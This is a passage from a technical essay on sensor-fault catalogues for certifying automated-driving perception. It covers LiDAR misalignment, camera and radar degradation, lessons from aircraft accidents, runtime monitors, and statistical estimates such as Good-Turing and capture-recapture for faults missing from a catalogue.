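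Glennie, Kusari and Facchin (2016), in *Calibration and Stability Analysis of the VLP-16 Laser Scanner*, found that three units of another model stayed stable between 0 and 40 °C. But over longer periods, individual lasers drifted enough to cancel the benefit of recalibration. Cars in cold countries spend part of the year below 0 °C, so the stability result cannot justify leaving temperature out of their fault catalogues.

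Both of those studies used older hardware. For newer sensors, Kettelgerdes (2023) presented a test bench that ages LiDARs through repeated temperature cycles and continuously records the laser's power and beam shape, the number of dead pixels and the internal calibration. Possenti and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kettelgerdes and others on how temperature shifts the calibration of automotive LiDARs. Such measurements could give physical values to severity levels like those in the Possenti toolkit, which nobody has yet calibrated. However, they concern the geometry inside the sensor, not the direction it points.

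### Focus and debris in cameras

Temperature changes alone appear to age cameras only mildly. In *Evaluating optical performance degradation of automotive cameras under accelerated aging*, Pandey (2026) put six series-production cameras through 2,000 temperature cycles, equivalent to 80% of their lifetime under an industry model. Sharpness rose slightly during the first 250 cycles, levelled off and then declined slowly. After the last cycle, every camera still had a contrast value above 0.5 for a fine pattern of 60 line pairs per millimetre, where 1 means no loss.

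The old camera's best focus had moved from the focal position of red light towards that of blue light, which lies closer to the lens. This suggests that the image sensor had moved forward. Red details would then lose more sharpness than blue ones, so a light blur filter that treats all colours equally wouldn't reproduce the fault. A network that relies on red brake lights might react differently to this uneven blur than to a uniform one.

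An experiment with six cameras is too small to reliably detect a defect that affects one camera in 1,000. Temperature cycling also doesn't reproduce the effects of gravel, vibration or years of sunlight. The result is a reasonable starting point for describing gradual change in a catalogue's focus entry, but not for setting the entry's upper limit.

Blur and calibration errors may also occur together. Kettelgerdes and Böhm measured a time-of-flight camera, which records distance as well as brightness, at different operating temperatures. Heat deformed the optical path, and precise calibration measurements could partly predict the resulting loss of sharpness. A workshop can therefore get information about both faults from one measurement. A catalogue that tests blur only with perfect calibration may leave out the usual case.

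The factory can set the severity range for debris trapped on the image sensor. If it scraps every camera with a spot wider than 10 pixels, the catalogue entry can stop at 10 pixels plus the inspection error. Augustine and colleagues note that real examples are hard to collect because clean rooms prevent most of them, and that a cautious limit makes the factory scrap more cameras. The limit is only certain to hold at the time the camera leaves the factory. If a particle inside the housing later comes loose and lands on the image sensor, no one will inspect the sensor before the next drive.

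### Dust and mud on radar

*Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies* (Kang, Hamidi and colleagues, 2025) reports how much radar signal passes through a plastic plate dirtied with standard test dust. The signal was between 76 and 81 GHz, the range that modern car radars use.

A radar signal crosses the dirt twice, on the way out and on the way back, and the strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance. If a layer weakens the signal by L decibels in one direction, the detection range falls to a fraction

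10^(−2L/40) = 10^(−L/20)

of its clean value. A one-way loss of 6 decibels therefore halves the range. The table applies this formula to the measured losses.

| Condition of the plate | One-way loss (decibels) | Range left, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Dry dust | At most 3 | At least 71% |
| Wet mud | 8.4 to 16.5 | 38% down to 15% |
| Mud after 5 minutes in an oven | 1.4 to 7.1 | 85% down to 44% |
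| Mud after 10 minutes in an oven | At most 2.9 | At least 72% |

Water clearly causes most of the degradation. In an earlier test, a small pool of clean water weakened the signal by more than 20 decibels where it was thickest, which would reduce the range to less than a tenth of its normal value.

Kang and colleagues conclude that a 3-decibel loss from dust shortens the sensor's range by 10%, but their own formula gives 29%. A catalogue should therefore record the measured loss in decibels and calculate the range from it.

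They also put the mud in front of a complete radar, with a device that imitated a large object 30 metres away. At 77 GHz, one kind of wet mud had a one-way loss of 16.1 decibels, so the echo should have weakened by about 32. The radar's reading fell by only 16.5, possibly because it couldn't fall below the radar's own background noise. The radar keeps 39% of its range if the smaller figure is right, and 16% if the larger one is. For a radar that normally detects a pedestrian at 100 metres, the severity range would therefore extend to either 39 metres or 16.

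The drying times shouldn't go into a catalogue unchanged, because they were measured in an oven at 42 °C. On a wet road, spray can keep the mud moist for a whole journey. The samples also lay flat, and dust slides more easily off an upright radar cover. Kang and colleagues consider their heaviest layer of dry dust unlikely on a real car.

Dust in the air is a separate fault. *Vehicle Autonomy to Ecosystem Intelligence*, a 2026 review of vision systems in surface mining, explains that dust particles are several hundred times smaller than the wavelength of a car radar, so the signal passes through a dust cloud with little loss. Radar range stayed stable in long trials on mining trucks. A single "dust" entry in the catalogue would combine a condition that radar handles well with one that can become serious as soon as it rains.

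### Two aircraft accidents

Accident reports can reveal fault patterns that laboratory measurements miss. Two well-known accidents involved Airbus A330s. They show what engineers can overlook when specifying faults, but not how neural networks respond to faults, because both aircraft used conventional software.

On Qantas flight 72 in October 2008, one of three units that supply air data began to send false spikes. Some of them greatly overstated the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight-control computers were designed to ignore a sudden jump in the readings and use the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present when that period ended, the false value could get through. The computers then reacted to a stall that wasn't happening and pushed the nose down. The aircraft dived suddenly twice, and more than 100 people were injured.

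The filter could handle each spike on its own, but the interval between spikes made them dangerous. A catalogue entry that gives only the size and duration of a spike would have missed this, and so would a test that injected one spike per flight. An entry for intermittent faults therefore needs a range of intervals between occurrences, including intervals that match any timer in the system.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report also gives a usable fault frequency, which is rare. It lists three known cases of this failure in more than 128 million hours of air-data unit operation, or about one in 43 million hours. Few developers could have found such a fault through test flights.

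Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had temporarily blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three so that its computers could compare the readings and reject one that disagreed, but the ice affected the probes together. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew, who didn't recognise the situation, lost control.

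The probes recovered within about a minute, long before the aircraft hit the water. A sensor fault can therefore end well before its consequences do, so a test should continue after the data returns to normal.

The severity range was also in doubt. The probes had met the icing requirements of the time, but French investigators later asked EASA to review whether those requirements reflected the ice crystals found at high altitude. An engineer could therefore have listed ice in a fault catalogue and tested for it properly without covering those crystals.

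### Investigations of driving systems in poor visibility

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system, after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and examined, among other things, whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately.

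That question concerns the "assumed detection" field of a catalogue entry. In glare, every component can be working and the system can still fail to detect that the camera image is no longer good enough. The developer then needs separate tests for how the system drives in glare and how reliably it detects glare and warns the driver.

Opening an investigation doesn't establish the cause of a crash. The four crashes can't be used to calculate a failure rate either, because they don't show how many hours the other cars drove safely in glare. They are mainly useful for confirming that these conditions belong in a catalogue.

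### A worked entry for LiDAR misalignment

A yaw error means that the LiDAR has turned to the left or right on its mounting. If it has turned by θ, an object at distance d appears to one side of its true position by

d · tan θ

An error of 0.5° shifts an object's measured position by 0.44 metres at a distance of 50 metres and by 0.87 metres at 100 metres. The larger shift is enough to make a cyclist at the roadside appear to be in the car's path.

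To set the severity range, an engineer can add up what is left after calibration and what accumulates before the next inspection:

θ_max = e + m · r · T

Here e is the error that remains after calibration, r is the drift per month, T is the number of months between inspections, and m is a safety margin.

Two papers give similar values for e. *MODISSA* (2021), which describes a research vehicle, reports a remaining error of less than 0.1° after calibration, or 17 centimetres at 100 metres. *SensorX2car* (2023) tested a method that estimates the LiDAR's orientation during ordinary driving, and its yaw estimates varied by about 0.1°. Both values come from research teams, and a busy workshop may do worse.

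Published measurements of r for yaw are much harder to find. Chang and colleagues explain why mountings drift, but not how fast. The rest of this example therefore assumes a drift of 0.02° a month and a margin of 1.5. With an inspection every 12 months,

θ_max = 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.02 × 12 = 0.46°

which rounds up to 0.5°. The finished entry could look like this:

| Field | LiDAR yaw drift |
|---|---|
| Affected sensor | Roof LiDAR, before its data is combined with the camera's |
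| Mechanism | Vibration slowly turns the mounting |
| Transformation | Rotate every point by θ about the vertical axis |
| Severity range | θ from −0.5° to +0.5° |
| Time pattern | Grows over months; constant within a test drive |
| Permitted co-occurrence | 10% shorter LiDAR range, since vibration can also shift the lenses |
| Assumed detection | None between inspections |
| Pass criterion | Finds at least 95% of pedestrians within 50 m and places each within 0.6 m, at every θ |
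| Source for each number | 0.1° from published calibration results; drift, margin, range loss and pass criterion assumed |

Holding θ constant within a drive is reasonable here because, in a car driven 400 hours a year, θ would drift by less than 0.001° per hour of driving, even with the margin included.

The formula also makes the inspection interval part of the safety claim. If owners bring their cars in after two years instead of one, θ_max rises to 0.82° and the displacement at 50 metres to 0.72 metres. In the other direction, suppose that tests show the system is safe only up to 0.4°. The developer could retrain the network, or could keep it and require an inspection every ten months:

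(0.4 − 0.1) / (1.5 × 0.02) = 10

A kerb or a car wash can suddenly turn the LiDAR by a degree, and more frequent inspections would not limit the size of that shift. This sudden fault needs a separate entry, with a range that depends on how far the bracket can move or how quickly a monitor reacts. Chang and colleagues say misalignment is hard to detect from the LiDAR's data alone, so the monitor would probably compare the LiDAR with other sensors. The method in *SensorX2car* worked with one-minute stretches of driving, so a monitor built on it would leave the car exposed to the fault for about a minute, or more than 800 metres at 50 km/h.

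Other directions need separate values. In the same tests, estimates of roll, the sideways tilt of the sensor, varied by about 0.5°, five times as much as estimates of yaw. The starting value of 0.1° would therefore be too low for roll if the workshop used this method.

### The problem of obtaining fault frequencies

The drift rate had to be assumed, and this kind of gap is typical. A probabilistic certificate needs the share of driving time during which each fault is present, and almost nobody publishes it. Manufacturers and fleet operators have workshop and warranty records, but these show which products fail most, so companies have a good reason to keep them private. Chang and colleagues state that LiDARs fail more often than cameras and radars, and they chart the relative frequency of different LiDAR failures, but they give no rates. Public datasets don't fill the gap. Possenti and colleagues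 point out that those on difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather.

Even complete workshop records would omit many faults and causes. A dealership technician generally can't repair the inside of a LiDAR, so they replace the whole unit and may record only "LiDAR replaced". The cause could be a weak laser, a leaking seal or a worn bearing, and someone has to take the old unit apart to find out. An owner who wipes mud off the LiDAR's window leaves no record, although mud may be the most common fault.

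Counts based on confirmed repairs tend to underestimate intermittent faults most. Some faults never reach a workshop because nobody traces the symptoms to the sensor, and others disappear before the car arrives. If a misted lens has dried, for example, the technician will find a working camera and close the case.

A certificate also needs the duration of a fault, because the failure rate alone doesn't determine the share of driving time during which the fault is present. Suppose that a LiDAR mounting slips once in 10,000 hours of driving. If only the annual inspection finds it, the car drives for 200 hours on average with a misaligned LiDAR, and the fault is present during 2% of driving time. If a monitor finds it within a minute and stops the automated driving, the share is about 0.0002%.

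New hardware has another problem: it hasn't been on the road long enough. Suppose that 1,000 cars with a new LiDAR drive 400 hours each in their first year and none of the sensors fails. By the same reasoning as for test runs without a failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

3 / 400,000 = 7.5 failures per million hours

Over a car's 4,000-hour life, that would still allow up to 3% of the sensors to fail. The calculation also assumes that old sensors fail no more often than new ones, which is wrong for anything that wears out.

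Records from an older model may be a poor substitute, because the new model may fail differently. Flash LiDARs, which light up the whole scene at once, have no scanning mechanism, so decades of data on worn bearings wouldn't apply to them. Their own weaknesses may take years to appear. The cloud LiDARs that lost power were mostly early production units. The manufacturer may have improved later ones, in which case the early units' ageing rate would be too pessimistic for a new instrument.

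Some of the missing numbers would be fairly easy to collect. A manufacturer could choose cars at random when they come in for routine service and measure the LiDAR's yaw before adjusting it. Sampling only the cars of drivers who complain would overstate the problem, because those cars are more likely to have a bad sensor. If none of 299 randomly chosen cars had a LiDAR that had turned by more than 0.5°, the limit in the catalogue, the manufacturer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of serviced cars exceed that limit. The sample would still miss cars that never come in, and their LiDARs may well have drifted furthest.

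## How to draw a boundary around the faults and estimate what lies outside it

The LiDAR entry ended at 0.5° because an engineer could calculate how far the sensor would drift between inspections. Engineers can't do this for most faults, but they still have to decide where each severity range stops and which faults the catalogue can leave out. They could base that decision on what the device can physically do, what a person could still make out in the input, what a runtime monitor would detect, or how often the fault occurs. Whichever basis they choose, some faults will fall outside the boundary, and these may cause more failures than the faults inside it.

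### Physical limits of the device

An 8-bit camera can't deliver a pixel value above 255, and a driver that times out after 200 milliseconds can't deliver a frame 300 milliseconds late. An engineer can find limits like these in a design document or measure them on one device, without any field data. These limits can also bound a fault that has no natural maximum, such as delay. With this driver, the delay entry can end at 200 milliseconds, and anything longer belongs under dropout.

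This works well for faults with one or two parameters. It excludes almost nothing when a fault can change every pixel separately, because every possible image has pixel values between 0 and 255. Like a large norm ball, the set then includes images in which the pedestrian has vanished. No detector could pass an entry that permitted "any output the camera can produce", so the catalogue still needs a formula for each fault.

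A physical limit applies only while the part that provides it is intact. A bracket may keep a sensor from turning more than 2° while its bolts hold, but let it turn to any angle once a bolt has sheared. Software limits can also change. For example, a driver update may extend the wait from 200 to 500 milliseconds. The entry should name the part or software version that the limit depends on.

The range may also be far too wide to be useful. Mud can physically cover a whole lens, but nobody expects a system with one camera to keep driving when that happens. The catalogue needs another criterion for when the system is allowed to stop operating.

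### The point at which people can no longer do the task

One way to draw the boundary is to require the system to handle image changes up to the point where a person no longer could. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured that limit for eight kinds of change, including blur, noise and frost, in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. About 2,000 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether each picture contained a car. Each kind of change had 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged each picture.

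The same setting can affect two pictures very differently. Extra brightness may reveal a car in a dark picture and hide one in a bright picture. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the visible change instead of the setting:

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an established estimate of how much of the original picture's information survives. Δᵥ is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the picture, and it approaches 1 as the picture becomes unusable. The limit is the value of Δᵥ at which people become significantly less accurate than they are on the originals. The table gives some of the limits for ordinary photographs and for a set of very small, low-resolution pictures.

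| Change | Limit, ordinary photographs | Limit, low-resolution pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | Not tested |
| Compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 0.91 | Not tested |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour changes | 0.48 | Not tested |

People tolerated much less compression and frost in the small pictures, and Hu and colleagues say that the limits apply only to images like those in the experiment. A car maker would have to repeat the experiment with its own camera and task, because finding a pedestrian 40 metres away is harder than noticing a car in a photograph. This would be practical, since the 5,000 judgements of altered pictures for one kind of change take about 17 minutes of viewing time in total.

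The experiment gives an engineer a measured reason for ending a range at a particular point, which the labels "moderate" and "severe" don't. But the limit depends partly on the number of participants. With more of them, a smaller loss of accuracy becomes statistically significant, so the limit moves down even if people see equally well. Fixing the permitted loss in advance, for example at 2 percentage points, would be better. The brief viewing time probably also makes the limit too strict, since a driver looks for longer and sees things move.

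For their pass criterion, Hu and colleagues compare the model's accuracy on original pictures with its average accuracy on all altered pictures inside the limit. This average can hide poor results near the limit, so a worst-case certificate would need the accuracy at each level of Δᵥ.

Many sensor faults have no human limit of this kind. Hu and colleagues chose their changes using a HAZOP checklist for computer vision, but removed all its entries about time because changing a single picture can't represent them. Their changes therefore don't cover late, frozen or missing frames. It is also unclear what the comparison would mean for radar, since people don't drive by reading radar scans.

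A human limit is best treated as the minimum the system must tolerate. Drivers who can't see through the windscreen slow down or stop, and they remain responsible for doing so safely, so a catalogue that ends at the human limit needs a separate requirement for what the car does beyond it.

### The point at which a monitor hands over

A catalogue could also stop at the severity where a runtime monitor detects the fault and switches to a fallback, such as a controlled stop. The monitor then has to react before the learned system fails. Suppose a detector starts to miss pedestrians when blur reaches 4 pixels, but the monitor detects blur only from 6 pixels. Between 4 and 6 pixels, the car can miss pedestrians without any warning. The severity range must therefore extend to 6 pixels, and the detector will fail the entry until someone improves the detector or the monitor.

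Monitors rarely have such a sharp threshold. If this one detects half of all cases at 6 pixels and 99% at 8, the range should probably extend to 8. A more sensitive setting would shorten the range but cause more false alarms. If a car has one real fault every 1,000 hours and one false alarm every 100, it already makes ten unnecessary stops for each necessary one.

During a handover, a remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a robotaxi's situation, according to Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 140 metres in ten seconds, so an automatic fallback has to control it until the assistant is ready. If the fallback relies on the same misted camera, the fault disables the fallback too. Koopman also warns that an event such as a power cut could make many robotaxis request help at the same time.

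Unlike the other boundaries, a monitor might handle faults that nobody listed. Sahu and Carlan recommend monitors for this reason, as a filter for defects that are unknown or that developers know about but haven't addressed. They suggest measuring the leftover risk by the inputs that pass the monitor and still make the system fail. If a monitor stops 900 of 1,000 drives with a faulty sensor, and the system fails in 20 of the other 100, the leftover share is 2% of all the drives. This figure holds only for the mixture of faults in those drives.

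The monitor may not do as well on unlisted faults. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn that a monitor's ability to detect errors may vary from one threat to another. They say its tests should include every threat that the safety analysis has identified. This is good advice, but the monitor's test list, like the fault catalogue, will still omit any fault that the analysts missed. If they forgot condensation inside the lens, they will test neither the detector nor the monitor on it. Monitors can also miss ordinary faults. The camera-health network in DRIVE-C, for example, had limited sensitivity to noise and poor focus.

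Many monitors look for data unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues point out that such data can be harmless, and that data can be dangerous even when it resembles the training data. A frozen frame, for example, looks entirely familiar. They would rather judge a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions, which is also what matters for a catalogue.

Another kind of monitor checks a safety rule and needs no list of camera faults. In an example from the survey, a factory robot must not hit people, so the monitor compares the robot's braking distance with a laser's measurement of the distance to the nearest obstacle. This works despite any camera fault, as long as the laser works correctly. However, a car that braked hard for every object near its path would be barely usable, and telling a pedestrian from a vehicle requires learned perception again. *Software Risk and Autonomy*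 (Koopman, 2018) recommends a similar arrangement, in which a simple "checker" is fully responsible for safety and the complex "doer" needn't be trusted, but its slides show only question marks for perception based on machine learning.

### A minimum frequency of occurrence

Engineers could leave out any fault that occurs less than once in, say, 10 million hours. They would first have to know how often each fault occurs, and manufacturers rarely publish this.

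Even with perfect records, limiting the rate of each omitted fault doesn't limit their combined rate. If 1,000 omitted faults each occur once in 10 million hours on average, one of them occurs every 10,000 hours. An analyst could also leave out a common fault by splitting it into rarer ones. Condensation might exceed the limit as a single entry, but if it were split into 20 entries for different parts of the lens, each might fall below the limit. The limit should therefore apply to the combined rate of all omitted faults.

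Whether a fault counts as rare also depends on the size of the fleet. A million cars driven 400 hours a year would experience a fault with a rate of one in 10 million hours about 40 times a year. The air-data fault that injured more than 100 people on Qantas flight 72 was rarer than one in 10 million hours. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent, milder one. A frequency limit should therefore be lower for faults that could kill someone.

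### Good-Turing: estimating the share of unseen faults

A boundary can deal only with faults that someone has thought of. Field reports can give an idea of how many others there are. Suppose that a fleet operator has sorted 400 fault reports into classes. Dirt on the lens accounts for dozens of them, but 12 reports are the only one of their class. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

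share of future reports from unseen classes ≈ n₁ / N = 12 / 400 = 3%

where n₁ is the number of classes with exactly one report and N is the total number of reports.

This works because 12 of the 400 reports belong to a class that appears in none of the other 399. If the reports arrived in a random order, the last one therefore had a 3% chance of belonging to a new class, and the chance for the next report is almost the same.

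The 3% estimate assumes that the catalogue includes all 12 fault classes reported only once. The same method estimates that these classes will account for a share 2n₂/N of future reports, where n₂ is the number of classes reported exactly twice. If there are eight of these, the share is 4%, and a catalogue that left out the classes reported once, perhaps as flukes, would miss about 7% of future reports.

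The estimate assumes that future reports come from the same mixture as past ones. It fails if the operator buys a new camera model or expands from a mild climate to a desert. It also assumes that the reports are independent. If 200 of the 400 came from one bad batch of connectors, and the operator has since replaced them all, only the other 200 are useful for predicting future reports. They contain the same 12 single cases, so the estimate doubles to 6%.

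The estimate depends just as much on how the operator defines a class. Filing every fault under "camera problem" would leave no single cases and give an estimate of 0%, while treating every crack as a new class would push the estimate towards 100%. The operator should settle the definitions before counting. With only 12 single cases, the estimate is also subject to chance, and the true share could easily be 2% or 5%.

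The estimate also describes reports, which are not the same as faults, so it takes no account of faults that nobody notices.

### Capture-recapture: comparing two lists

Before a system is in service, engineers can compare lists made by different analysts. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. If one team lists 30 faults, another lists 25, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is

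30 × 25 / 20 = 37.5

The second team found 20 of the first team's 30 faults, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all faults, then its 25 faults are two-thirds of the total, which would be 37.5. The two lists together contain 35 different faults, so two or three are probably missing from both.

This estimate is too low if one team borrowed from the other. Suppose the second team copied eight of the shared faults and would otherwise have missed them. Its own work then produced 17 faults, 12 of them shared, and the estimated total becomes 30 × 17 / 12 = 42.5. The estimated number of faults missing from both lists rises from 2.5 to 7.5.

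Even teams that never communicate will underestimate the total if some faults are harder to think of than others. If two teams each have a 90% chance of finding each of 30 obvious faults and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 obscure ones, their lists will average 29 faults each, with an average of 24.5 in common. The estimated total is then 29 × 29 / 24.5, or about 34, although there are 50 faults.

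Two published camera lists illustrate both problems. Ceccarelli and Secci list 26 faults, and Tian and colleagues, who developed FADE, list 16. A strict comparison finds about eight in common: broken lens, wrong brightness, blur, noise, dust inside the camera, rain, condensation and ice. That gives an estimated total of 52 faults, 18 of them on neither list. Whether to match mud with dirt and overexposure with flare is a matter of judgement, but doing so raises the overlap to ten and lowers the estimated total to about 42, which reduces the number on neither list from 18 to about ten.

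Both estimates are probably too low, because the lists are not independent. Tian and colleagues cite the earlier camera studies and divide the camera into the same five parts. Neither list includes lost or late frames, since the data link isn't one of those parts. More teams working from the same five parts would probably omit such faults too, and their agreement would make the lists look nearly complete.

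A manufacturer that wants a useful estimate should have one team list faults by camera part and another list them by camera function, without the teams seeing each other's work. Someone outside both teams should then decide which entries match. The result will still be only a minimum for the number of faults missing from the catalogue.

### Held-out faults: estimating the harm of the unknown

To estimate how the system will behave when an unlisted fault occurs, developers can tune it on part of the catalogue and test it on the rest. Capture-recapture and Good-Turing don't estimate this.

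Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) explain that testing on the same faults isn't enough, because developers who keep fixing a system until it passes a simulation remove only the bugs that simulation can find. Software testers call this the pesticide paradox, since a pesticide leaves behind the insects it doesn't kill.

With 20 fault classes, the developers could make four groups of five, train on three groups, test on the fourth, and repeat until each group has been the test group. Similar faults, such as motion blur and poor focus, should stay in the same group, because training on one may help the system handle the other.

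Suppose the system is tested on 20 held-out fault classes and fails in 20% of the drives. More drives with the same classes may not make this figure much more precise, because results may vary more between classes than between drives. In the extreme case, the system always fails on four of the classes and never on the other 16. If the 20 are a random sample of possible classes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all possible classes that cause failure is then about 6% to 44%.

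But engineers list the faults they can imagine and test the ones they can simulate, so the listed faults aren't a random sample. Unlisted faults may be stranger and do more harm, so 20% is probably optimistic. The classes are also no longer unseen once the developers use the results to redesign the network. A laboratory could avoid this by keeping a few classes secret.

Developers can test a monitor the same way, by leaving several fault classes out when they build it and then measuring how many faults from those classes it catches. The result is more realistic than the monitor's score on the faults it was built for.

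### How unlisted faults affect the failure rate

The estimates can now go into one formula. If faults occur at a rate λ, a share u of them is unlisted, and the system fails in a share p of listed faults and q of unlisted ones, the failure rate is

R = λ × [(1 − u) × p + u × q]

Suppose 3% of faults are unlisted, and the system fails in 1% of the listed faults and all of the unlisted ones. Out of 1,000 faults, the 970 listed ones would cause 9.7 failures on average and the 30 unlisted ones would cause 30, about three times as many. A certificate giving a failure rate of 1% under listed faults would be correct, although the system would fail in almost 4% of all faults.

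The table shows what happens if one assumption changes at a time.

| Case | Failures from listed faults, per million hours | Failures from unlisted faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 9.7 | 30 | 39.7 |
| System fails in 0.5% of listed faults | 4.9 | 30 | 34.9 |
| Only 1.5% of faults are unlisted | 9.9 | 15 | 24.9 |
| Monitor safely handles half of the unlisted faults | 9.7 | 15 | 24.7 |
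| System fails in 20% of unlisted faults | 9.7 | 6 | 15.7 |

Making the system twice as robust to the listed faults removes only 12% of all failures. A developer in this position should spend the next month looking for missing faults or improving the fallback, even though neither would raise the score on the catalogue.

The assumption that every unlisted fault causes a failure is deliberately pessimistic. Unlisted faults cause more failures than listed ones only if the system fails in more than about 32% of the unlisted cases. At the 20% failure rate from the held-out test, listed faults would cause more failures. The true rate could be above or below 32%, so a safety case should state which rate it uses and why.

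### The heavy-tail argument

Koopman doubts that engineers can make an automated vehicle safe by finding and fixing rare cases one by one. In his 2018 slides, he imagines a billion-mile test of a car that meets an unsafe surprise every million miles on average. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurs about ten times during the test, and with luck the engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs about once every 100 billion miles, so the test reveals only about 1% of them. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

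This is the heavy-tail problem, in which each rare case hardly matters but together they are too common to ignore. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch also say that developers can't neglect such tails, and that nobody can determine every relevant property of an open world. Koopman and Widen (2024) object in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the terminology of current safety standards emphasises specifically identified hazards, while vehicles without a human driver have to operate in an open world. The objection applies directly to a fault catalogue, because it is a list of identified hazards.

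With enough field reports, an operator can tell which of Koopman's two cases is closer to the truth, instead of assuming a heavy tail or ruling one out. Both cases produce about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost every kind would appear more than once, and the Good-Turing estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the surprises would be the only one of their kind, and the estimate would be 99%.

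Sensor faults may well have a lighter tail than road scenes. Koopman's later article concerns unusual situations on the road and sets equipment defects aside. A camera has a limited number of parts, and many causes change the data in similar ways. The catalogue may not list an insect on the lens as a cause, but an occlusion entry may still cover the dark patch it makes. An operator could calculate the Good-Turing estimate twice, once with reports sorted by cause and once with them sorted by effect on the data. If the second figure is much lower, the catalogue covers more than its list of causes suggests.

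The argument is stronger for combinations of faults and traffic situations. The position of a dark patch or the timing of a spike can decide whether it does any harm. There may be too many of these combinations to list, even if the sensor faults alone make a manageable list. A catalogue that covers every effect still needs good evidence about the scenes used in the tests.

In the later article, Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, says developers need to catch only enough rare cases to leave an acceptable risk, so he doesn't conclude that all certification is pointless. He thinks robotaxis that handle rare cases without human help are easily a decade away from that level, if they can reach it at all. Koopman and Wagner (2020) would base the decision to deploy on a combination of testing, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture.

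### A certificate that can be revised

Supporters of the opposing view accept that the catalogue is incomplete. They would certify a system against the version issued on a given date, add a monitor for faults outside it, and require the operator to add new faults from field reports. ISO 21448's requirements on unknown scenarios and monitoring lend some support to this approach.

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that driverless freight trains on open tracks can already be certified. Their design uses machine learning only for perception and leaves most other safety functions to conventional software. Three subsystems, each with two channels, check for obstacles, and the train goes into a safe state unless all three agree. They calculate a hazard rate below one per 10 million hours for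 trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, even if all the sensors are cameras. They consider it infeasible today to produce convincing evidence of safety for high-speed passenger trains without staff.

Their result depends on the channels failing independently, but fog, low sun or a shared software error could make all three subsystems wrongly report a clear track at the same time. They recommend adding other types of sensors to reduce the risk further, which would help with some of these common causes. The case is a good argument for certifying a narrow task with a safe way to stop, but it applies much less to a car in city traffic, where stopping can itself be dangerous.

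It also shows how much evidence a strict target requires. If a car with one sensor fault in 1,000 hours had to meet the same limit of one hazard in 10 million hours, at most one fault in 10,000 could be both unlisted and harmful. By the same reasoning as for the 299 test runs, the operator would need about 30,000 further fault reports without such a case, which means 30 million hours of driving. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would take nine months. A test fleet of 20 cars, each driven 2,000 hours a year, would take 750 years. The operator could therefore gather enough evidence to justify large-scale deployment only after deploying at that scale, unless the first cars operate under tight restrictions or human supervision.

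Updates reduce the risk only if the same faults recur. Suppose the 30 unlisted failures per million hours come from 30 faults, each occurring once in a million hours. In the fleet of 100,000 cars, each fault would appear about 40 times a year, so the operator would soon find them all. If each repair took three months, the faults would still cause about 300 failures in the meantime. In Koopman's case of 100,000 different surprises, hardly any fault would recur, so repairs would achieve almost nothing and only a monitor or a cautious fallback could help.

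*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), by Koopman, Kane and Black, considers a defence in which an operator watches for unusual situations and near misses, and responds before the same thing causes an accident. The paper warns that this fails if many vehicles encounter the problem at the same moment. A blizzard can blind every car in a city, and a leap second could disrupt the clocks of a whole fleet, along with the timestamps on all its sensor data. The operator would have no time to respond between the first failure and the others. Faults that one event can trigger in many vehicles therefore need to be in the catalogue before deployment, even if they are very rare.

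Developers may be unable to fix a fault even once it is in the catalogue. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. A revisable certificate should therefore specify what happens between the discovery of a new fault and a successful retest. The operator might have to slow the cars down, avoid certain weather or take the cars off the road.

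The certificate could also lapse at a numerical threshold, such as when more than 1% of the last 1,000 fault reports belong to classes that are not in the catalogue. The regulator could then check a measurable claim, and the certificate would lapse before a growing gap in the catalogue caused many accidents. But the operator would have a strong incentive to classify new faults as ones already in the catalogue, so someone independent would have to sort the reports.
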